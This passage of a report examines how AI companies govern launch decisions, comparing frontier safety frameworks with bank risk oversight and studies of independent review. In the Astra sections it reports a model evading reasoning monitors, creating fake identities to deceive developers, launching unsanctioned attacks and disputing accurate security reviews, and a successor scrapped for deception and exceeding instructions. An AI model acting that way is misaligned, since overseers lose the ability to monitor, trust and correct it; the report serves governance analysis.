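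In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The company reportedly called this part of a "streamlining" process (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). The team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February, moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI.

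OpenAI denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which published *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026). The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, and The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. In both accounts, separate people lead work on separate risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team.

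Embedding reviewers in engineering teams has advantages. The Next Web points out that warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, and that its members may know less about the models than the engineers do. Many security organisations have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason. A cyber specialist who works alongside the engineers might see a dangerous ability emerge halfway through training, whereas a separate team would learn of it from a report.

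The main drawback of dividing the decision among several people inside the product teams is that nobody may see how the risks combine. One specialist might find that a model can steal passwords, and another that it can work for days without help. Either ability could be tolerable alone, but a model with both could break into a company over a weekend. The Next Web also raises a concern about accountability. Regulators, reporters and staff could hold a named team responsible for a decision afterwards, which is harder when several people in the teams that ship the product share it.

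OpenAI slowed its next model in early August after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached a critical threshold. Defenders of the new structure can fairly point out that the company still held back a model. But OpenAI did not say who made the decision, and it was under heavy scrutiny over Hugging Face at the time, so the episode is weak evidence of how the structure would work under less scrutiny. Preparedness may not have made such decisions before the change either. In 2025, OpenAI had consolidated its safety governance under a committee called the Safety Advisory Group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

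Where reviewers sit probably matters less than who controls their careers. A biology specialist could work beside the model's developers every day while the head of safety set the specialist's pay and decided on promotions. This arrangement would keep most of the benefit of being close to the work. OpenAI's description fits it up to Jain's level. If Jain reports to the executive who runs both research and safety, every objection passes through someone who is also responsible for getting research done. The EU's Code of Practice instead recommends an executive for risk monitoring who does not run research or product development.

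### The dismissals of October 2026

Few reviewers will use these powers if they could lose their jobs for objecting. In 2024, current and former staff at AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which called for protection for employees who raise concerns. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* printed the text. California's SB 53 has since given safety staff some protection when they report a catastrophic danger.

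On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an AI risk evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the breach independently. Forlini (2026) describes Wang as a programme manager in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

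OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told NPR that each researcher had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI did not publish the specific violations. It reportedly fired the researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages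 turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt. He was then at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation.

The three replied on October 8 in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). They denied leaking a story to the press and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each also answered a separate allegation:

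- Korbak said that a manager told him, without details and with nothing in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The letter describes policies for the investigation as still "being developed in real time".
- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. He said that he had discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
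- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said that she had asked for its removal, which the IT department failed to carry out, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident she told the executive within minutes.

An outsider can't tell from this who is right. Two of the three had investigated the breach, which is consistent with retaliation. However, people on that investigation also handled unusually sensitive material and talked to outsiders more than most colleagues did, so they had more chances to break the rules, or to seem to. Disappearing messages could hide a leak or simply be someone's usual setting. None of the published accounts describes the three trying to block a particular launch, so the case is not a direct test of what happens to a reviewer who uses a veto.

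Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 was similar in some ways. The main official reason was that he had leaked information by sharing a document with outside researchers. According to *OpenAI #8*, he said he was told that his security memo was why the company dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. These two disputed cases suggest a weakness in any protection for objectors, though they don't establish that OpenAI punishes them. Safety staff handle secrets and talk to outsiders as part of the job, so an employer can nearly always find a rule about information that they may have broken.

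The effect of the dismissals on colleagues doesn't depend on the true reason for them. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if normal conduct last month is grounds for dismissal now, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". An employee who believes OpenAI's account but doesn't know what the three did may still speak to METR less often or raise fewer objections. OpenAI may have had good legal reasons to withhold the details, since employers often don't discuss individual dismissals. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concluded more broadly that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

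On October 29 the twenty House Democrats asked chief executive Sam Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also asked him to explain by November 13 what the three had shared and why it justified firing them. Any company would find such a broad promise hard to keep, because some safety information is also dangerous or secret. Constantin reports that the lawmakers also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. The answer would help show whether there is a pattern.

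A narrower safeguard would require a board committee to approve the dismissal of anyone in a review role, based on written reasons that the employee has had a chance to answer. The lender could apply this rule for a year after a reviewer objects to a launch, and extend it to demotions and transfers, which can also silence a reviewer. Managers could still remove someone who leaked customers' data, but they would have to show the evidence to people with no stake in the launch. At OpenAI, the three employees made their case to the oversight bodies only after losing their jobs.

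Clear written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations would also help. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out such rules, and the company said it agreed with their recommendations. A researcher could then check the rules before sending a document to METR, and a committee could later judge the researcher's conduct against them.

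## Who does this work at the leading AI companies?

At the leading AI companies, safety researchers and senior committees do most of the second-line work, and top executives usually make the final decision. The companies' published policies don't describe a separate risk function quite like a large bank's. In a 2022 paper, since published in a journal, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a structure much closer to a bank's.

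### A chief risk officer for an AI company

Schuett puts the research and product teams in the first line, under the executives who run them, such as a chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. The second line would consist of the legal and compliance team and a risk management team under a chief risk officer. The chief risk officer would be solely accountable for the risk management process and report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

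In Schuett's scheme, a company's lawyers belong to the second line if they only advise, for example by writing legal opinions, and to the first line if they make the decisions that keep the company within the law.

Big technology companies already had risk teams in 2022, but those teams worried mostly about lawsuits and reputation. Schuett wanted to widen their duties and advised against creating separate AI risk teams because that could leave responsibility unclear. Research labs such as OpenAI usually had no risk team, so they would have to set one up or give the job to people in other teams.

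Many AI companies also have technical safety, ethics, policy or governance teams that could take on second-line work. Schuett thinks companies should arguably avoid this, because those teams rarely see risk management as their responsibility. A safety researcher may see the job as making the next model safer rather than judging whether the current one is safe enough to launch.

Schuett's advice is hard to carry out because reviewers need technical expertise. A reviewer at an AI company may have to judge whether a model can break into a well-protected web browser, and few risk officers or lawyers could tell a good test of that from a bad one. Most of the people who could are safety researchers. A company could address this by moving some of them into the chief risk officer's team, where they would answer to a different boss.

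### What a capability threshold does

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have all published frontier safety frameworks. Most rely on capability thresholds, which a model crosses by doing well at something dangerous. The company must then add safeguards and show that they are good enough. The small-business lender's pass marks work differently, because its complaints assistant fails if it makes too many errors.

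The lender's product team wants a high score, whereas an AI company's product team in a hurry would prefer a low score on a hacking test, and the easiest way to get one is to test half-heartedly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) guards against this by having testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available. It also treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

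OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of capability.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making one without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
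| AI self-improvement | Is worth a skilled mid-career assistant to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, because it could do damage inside the company or be stolen. If OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

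These thresholds cover only the most severe harms. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The sycophantic GPT-4o update and the lender's wrong appeal deadlines fell far below it. An AI company therefore needs some other review for ordinary faults, and its frontier safety framework may contain little about who carries out that review.

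### OpenAI

Before OpenAI deploys a model covered by its Preparedness Framework, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model needs safeguards, a Safeguards Report explains how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group assesses the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It can also ask for more tests or propose stricter conditions.

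The Safety Advisory Group is the nearest thing OpenAI has to a second line. It approves the company's accounts of how each kind of harm could happen and decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear. But it can only advise on launches. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, which does not have the ability to "filibuster" under the framework. The group is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

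If the lender copied this arrangement, its chief executive would choose the reviewers every year and could launch the loan system before they had finished. Reviewers who wanted another term would have a reason not to object too often. The arrangement does have the advantages that one person is clearly responsible for the decision and a divided committee can't hold up a launch indefinitely.

OpenAI's board offers a stronger check. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair in September 2024, and chief executive Sam Altman is no longer a member. However, the framework does not require the committee to approve a model before launch, so the directors have to learn about a problem early enough to act on it. Outsiders also know little about the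 advisory group below the board, whose members OpenAI did not identify when it published the framework in April 2025.

A second policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. Its threshold for a disaster is lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and it adds two risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. The legal department oversees changes to the policy, and the chief compliance officer is among those who can propose them.

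OpenAI also promises ongoing legal and compliance reviews of whether its risk management staff follow the framework. This is the closest OpenAI comes to Schuett's proposal, but a reviewer could confirm that every report was complete and on time without assessing whether the model was safe.

The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for the EU, which covers the first of the four roles in the EU's Code of Practice. The public framework does not name an executive for the Code's second-line role or an internal auditor for its third-line role, although it is only a summary of a longer document.

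A critic's 2025 review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible than the old one but complained that it "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the reviewer objected that OpenAI does not say how sure it must be that the safeguards meet this standard. The lender's limit of 1 error in 100 replies, with 95% confidence, leaves much less room for argument. Nobody could set such a precise limit for the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack, but OpenAI could at least publish the failure rate it allows when it tests its safeguards.

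### Anthropic

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its published version history lists eight versions, from September 2023 to version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.0, a complete rewrite in February 2026, introduced published safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all of the company's deployed models.

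A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy and is meant to hold the company to it, but the post has gone to people who also lead research. In October 2024 it passed from one co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan, who was also the chief science officer, a role Schuett would put at the top of the first line. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the officer and the chief executive made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether to deploy it, and then informed the board.

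At Anthropic, much of the evidence comes from the Frontier Red Team, which tests what models can do in areas such as hacking and biology. Other employees have criticised the company's conclusions. A separate internal team and METR, an outside organisation, both reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. These reviewers did nearly the same job as a validator, since they judged someone else's evidence and published their disagreements.

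Anthropic's most unusual check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in the company and can elect most of its board. In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. The trust's approval could make outside reviewers less dependent on the managers whose work they judge. The trust can't use these powers to stop a launch, although it could eventually replace the directors.

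Anthropic has sometimes changed its standard shortly before applying it. On May 14, 2025, it amended its security rules for more dangerous models so that they no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under those rules. The company called the change minor, and it may have had good reason to make it, because few organisations can stop a skilled employee with inside access. But a reviewer at the lender would have asked why the rules changed so close to the launch.

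Thresholds can also become harder to apply as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Who interprets a test matters more when the answer depends on judgement, so a company then needs someone with no stake in the launch to take part.

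The company has been fairly open about its own lapses. In October 2024 it reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal in each case. The delay is trivial, but an independent reviewer should catch faults like the weak techniques before launch, since they can make a model look less capable than it is.

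In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even when its policy does not require a pause. This freedom is much less useful than a duty to pause would be to a reviewer arguing with an executive, because the executive is equally free not to pause.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. If a model reaches a level, its developers write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body must find that argument adequate before general release. The previous version named three councils that could act, including one for all of Google. The framework does not specify which council reviews a given model. This matters because the Google-wide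 council is further from the developers than DeepMind's own AGI Safety Council, which DeepMind co-founder and chief scientist Shane Legg led in 2025.

Microsoft's February 2025 framework rates a model's risk from low to critical. Staff send the assessment, with a recommendation, to the executive officers in charge of AI governance or their delegates, who make the final decision. The process is also subject to internal audit and board oversight. On paper this is probably the closest of the six to the three lines model, because the people who decide are responsible for governance and not for a product. The GPT-4 test in India predates this framework.

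Under its framework from the same month, Meta assessed whether a model would uniquely enable a specific catastrophe, such as the spread of a biological weapon. Research and product teams helped review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed, and a leadership team made the decision. Meta also has a large compliance organisation that reviews its products. This organisation resembles Schuett's second line more closely than anything at OpenAI or Anthropic, but the framework did not give it the power to decide on frontier models.

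In August 2025 xAI published the most measurable limits of the six. Its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions on subjects such as weapons, and should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. A reviewer could easily check both limits, but the second is very weak, because a model that lied 49% of the time on the test would pass. xAI also planned to name a "risk owner" for each major risk, which is a first-line role, and it described no separate group to challenge the owners.

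### How separate are the challengers?

The first line is similar at all six companies, where researchers and product teams build the models. The table shows who does the rest of the work. It uses the 2025 frameworks except where this section describes a later one.

| Company | Gathers evidence | Closest to a second line | Closest to a third line | Makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and research staff, outside testers | Safety Advisory Group, legal and compliance reviews | No internal audit role in its public frameworks | Chief executive or delegate, though the board can reverse it |
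| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team and other researchers | Responsible Scaling Officer, internal critics | Outside reviewers approved by the trust | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Safety researchers | Safety councils | Alphabet's internal audit | A corporate governance body |
| Microsoft | Model developers and safety staff | AI governance staff | Internal audit | Executives in charge of AI governance |
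| Meta | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several disciplines | Internal audit | A leadership team |
| xAI | Model developers | None described | None described | Not specified |

The third-line entries give the large technology companies too much credit. Schuett found that their internal auditors often neglected the risks AI poses to society. Auditors who check a company's accounts every year may never have read a report on what its AI models can do.

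At most of these companies, the challengers are somewhat independent of the team that trained a particular model but much less independent of the executives who want it launched. OpenAI's leadership chooses its advisory group, and Anthropic's officer has been both a challenger and one of the two people who decide. A bank's chief risk officer does not usually run the trading floor as well, but bank reviewers do share a chief executive with the people they review, so the difference between banks and AI companies is one of degree.

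The best counterargument is that nobody understands these models better than the people who lead the research. A chief scientist alarmed by a test result can stop a training run the same afternoon, whereas a risk officer would first have to be persuaded. This works as long as the chief scientist is alarmed when they should be. A second line exists for the occasions when the person in charge is wrong, and an adviser whose job depends on that person is then in a weak position to challenge them.

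OpenAI could make its advisory group more independent without moving anyone to a different department. The board's safety committee would appoint the members, and leadership would have to send the committee written reasons before rejecting a recommendation. The members would still have their technical knowledge, and executives would find it harder to ignore them.

### Did OpenAI's threshold hold back Astra?

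A threshold matters only if a company makes a sacrifice when a model reaches it. OpenAI faced that test in August 2026 with Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face breach | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
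| August 18 | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run it had paused |
| September 1 | Confirmed the Critical rating and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

OpenAI was not yet certain when it first acted to slow the release of its Astra model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had reached its conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and expert assessments. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plans to delay the release. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber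 concerns.

The evidence for the rating came partly from OpenAI's own experts. They asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours, using previously unknown flaws.

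An outside evaluator, Irregular, got less clear results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that finding as an excuse to avoid the Critical rating, but it gave Astra that rating anyway, which is good evidence that it took the threshold seriously.

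OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. If the monitoring system raised its most serious alarm and staff could not show within 30 minutes that it was false, they were expected to pause the work. At launch, OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards would sometimes block ordinary users' harmless work.

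It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed the framework exactly. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework listed security controls for the High level but none for the Critical level, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. As of August 18, OpenAI had not made the update but was still promising one.

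According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls and held back some of the larger training runs. On a strict reading, "halt" means stopping all work until the standard exists, which OpenAI never did. OpenAI could reply that it did not confirm the rating until September 1, when it already had new requirements in place. Outsiders can't settle the question, because OpenAI described the safeguards it had added but did not publish a Critical standard to compare them with.

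OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face breach, not to Astra's rating, and it would probably have tightened security that summer regardless of Astra's capabilities. The threshold therefore does not explain the whole delay. It still seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools once it thought the model might be Critical.

### Were the safeguards enough?

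In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI relied on other safeguards, such as software that scans conversations, to catch requests that the model didn't refuse. In a test based on the Hugging Face breach, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

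OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their written reasoning, and it came to depend on this safeguard more even as the safeguard became weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI argued that this mattered less because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

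An outside test cast doubt on that reassurance. On September 28, 25 days after the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks "at a higher rate" than earlier OpenAI models. It had created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real. The two sets of tests differ, so both results may be accurate, but OpenAI had based part of its case for release on Astra's better behaviour.

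The biological rating received less attention but mattered just as much to the launch, because a Critical rating there would also have required a halt. OpenAI tested for it with four prediction tasks, three of them new, and Astra did not reach the warning level on any of them. On a task that involved predicting how well variants of a virus shell would package, it scored 0.528 against a warning level of 0.600. OpenAI called the levels preliminary and used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set those for the three new tasks. That is a reasonable start on a hard problem, but the company chose the tests, set the levels and graded the results, so an independent reviewer would want to know whether it fixed the levels before seeing Astra's scores.

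### Who made the call?

OpenAI has published one sentence directly about this. According to its system card, an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. So the company followed the order set out in its framework, and the advisers and leaders appear to have agreed.

The system card's account of the decision names no individuals. It does not state whether Altman or a delegate decided, whether any adviser disagreed, what conditions the group wanted, or whether the board's committee looked at the decision before September 3. These questions are more pressing because the first warning about Astra came only about a week after OpenAI reorganised its Preparedness team. A short record with a name, a time and a reason, like the lender's override form, would answer most of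 them without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

A later decision is better evidence that an objection inside OpenAI can stop a launch. In late September the company scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, recounts a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said its results on alignment tests were poor. Compared with earlier models, it was more likely to act deceptively and to go beyond its instructions. The news came the day before OpenAI's annual developer event, when a new model would have been especially welcome, and some users threatened to switch to Anthropic.

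OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). That bar is not one of the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, which measure dangerous abilities. The framework treats good alignment as one of several possible safeguards and sets no minimum score for it. OpenAI was therefore stricter than its published thresholds required, but because the bar is unpublished, the company could lower it next time without outsiders noticing. Jain explained the decision publicly, but it is unclear whether she made it.

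Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the choice but argues that no private company should be making it, partly because competitors may be less careful. He wants governments to assess new models and decide whether companies may release them. A government assessor would be independent of the company, which no internal reviewer can be. But the company's staff would still see bad test results first, and the assessor would depend on them to report those results.

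## Does independent challenge reduce harm?

When Schuett reviewed the research in 2022, he found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. The closest was a study of Denmark's 500 largest companies, in which firms that followed first- and second-line practices more fully tended to perform better financially, but this doesn't show that anyone was safer. Power, Ashby and Palermo had concluded in 2013 that the model was "not based on any clear evidence".

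Researchers have studied internal audit more, but some of that work relies on opinion. Schuett cites a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units.

Schuett suspects the gap exists partly because nobody can run randomised trials on how a company organises itself, but that may be too pessimistic. In India, economists ran such a trial on how factories' auditors are assigned and paid, and a rule change at a European bank came close to being one. Neither tested the whole three lines model, but both measured changes in harm.

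### A second opinion on mortgages

*Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) studied about 75,000 mortgage applications at one bank and found that involving risk managers cut defaults by more than half. Berg's 2014 working paper of the same title describes how the bank, a major European lender, made decisions between 2008 and 2011. It paid loan officers according to how much they lent and paid risk managers a fixed salary. The risk managers worked in one city, never spoke to borrowers, and usually decided within a day or two of first hearing about a case. They accepted about 80% of the applications that needed their approval.

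Loans that needed risk managers' approval defaulted slightly more often (3.18%) than loans that didn't (2.81%), because the bank sent the risk managers the riskier applications. Comparing the two rates doesn't show whether the reviews reduced defaults, so Berg used the bank's own rules to find similar loans with and without a review.

The bank's software gave each applicant a rating, with 1 the best, and calculated the loan as a share of the property's value. Until May 2009, risk managers reviewed only loans larger than the property's value. The bank then extended this review to some smaller loans. If a loan covered 90% to 100% of the property's value, a loan officer alone could still approve an applicant rated 5, but an applicant rated 6 now also needed a risk manager's approval.

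Berg first compared loans on either side of the new boundary. After May 2009, 4.36% of loans rated 5 defaulted within two years, compared with only 2.54% of loans rated 6, even though a 6 indicated higher risk. Before the change, there had been no such drop between the two ratings. Allowing for the trend across ratings, Berg estimated that review lowered the default rate by 2.8 percentage points.

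The second method was to compare loans that the new rule affected with loans that it didn't, before and after May 2009. The odds of default fell by almost 60% more among the affected loans. That drop came suddenly when the rule changed, so a gradual economic recovery is unlikely to explain it.

Loan officers sometimes changed an applicant's figures to avoid a review. The bank had kept every figure they entered, so Berg could repeat the analysis with the first figures entered. This reduced the estimated effect only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

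Berg credits the opposing incentives of loan officers and risk managers. In one case, a couple wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed work, and nobody had included the cost of repairs. The loan officer had a reason to overlook the omission, but the risk manager refused the loan. Review helped about as much with experienced loan officers as with new ones, so the risk managers probably weren't just better informed. In slides for a 2014 talk, Berg compared them with the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against making someone a saint. He wrote that the devil's advocate "doesn't know more" but has different incentives, and has an effect mostly by being present. The trader in Landier and colleagues' model likewise behaved better because she anticipated what the risk manager would refuse.

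This is good evidence that a second decision-maker can prevent losses, but it comes from one bank and one simple product during a financial crisis. Berg's data also included no loans checked by a second loan officer who was paid by volume like the first. Such an officer might also have noticed the missing repairs.

### Authority or just a title

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) report in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* that American banks with stronger risk functions have tended to be safer. They built an index for 74 of the largest listed bank groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and if the officer's pay was closer to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the directors who oversaw risk had worked in banking and met often.

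Ellul and Yerramilli compared the index with tail risk, the danger of very large losses, which they measured as the average fall in a bank's shares on the stock market's worst 5% of days. Between 2000 and 2008, a rise of one standard deviation in a bank's index was followed by a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in its tail risk the next year. Banks that scored well in 2006 also held fewer risky mortgage securities when the crisis came. The later journal version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* covers 1995 to 2010 and again links a higher index to lower tail risk.

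A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also hire a powerful risk officer, even if the officer didn't cause the caution. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences in culture. This doesn't fully remove the effect of a change in culture, such as when a new chief executive cuts risky trading and promotes the risk officer in the same year.

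The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a cleaner test possible. It required listed US bank groups with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer too. Some banks already had both, while others added them only because the law required it. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared banks that the law had forced to change with those that already complied, and banks just above each size threshold with those just below it.

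Neither the committees nor the officers reduced risk in either comparison, and one comparison gave weak evidence that a new chief risk officer increased it. Risk did fall after the law passed, but the fall wasn't larger at the banks that had to add these roles. With only 94 banks, the comparisons could have missed a modest benefit, and other new rules took effect in the same years.

The two results are compatible. Ellul and Yerramilli measured a risk officer's standing, while many banks could satisfy the law by giving someone a title. Balasubramanyan and colleagues conclude that other aspects of risk management may matter more than having the officer or the committee. They also cite Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, who found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, whereas having a risk committee made no difference.

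Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks that hired a chief risk officer between 1995 and 2010 went on to take more risk with derivatives. They attributed this to moral licensing, in which people feel freer to take risks because they have done something responsible. If that is right, a weak second line can be worse than none, because the product team relaxes and nobody else becomes more careful.

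### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most heavily polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for fine-particle emissions, but the true figure was 59%, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary of the experiment by the research centre J-PAL. Many auditors had probably skipped some measurements, because factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly.

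Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 factories. They made four changes over two years:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, enough to cover a proper audit.
- They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
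- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit. Some auditors worked in both halves of the experiment at the same time and were more truthful in the reformed half, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest people. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties.

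A second experiment, on inspections by the regulator's own teams, had less effect. In a longer report on the project, Duflo and colleagues describe raising inspections at a random half of about 960 factories from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. Formal citations more than doubled, but closures and other costly penalties hardly changed. In the preliminary results, pollution fell about half as much as under the audit reform, and the drop could have been due to chance. A firm that responds to every failure by adding reviews could similarly record more findings with few consequences for the people responsible.

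Gujarat's auditors were outside contractors, and the regulator that read their reports could close a factory. Second-line reviewers are employees, so their pay always comes from the company whose models they challenge. The experiment is therefore most relevant to the outside evaluators that AI companies hire. It also can't show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because every reformed factory got all of them. Still, a bank could copy most of the package. The head of model risk could assign reviewers to models at random, instead of letting product teams request the reviewers they prefer, and have someone else redo one review in five.

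### Assigned critics and sincere ones

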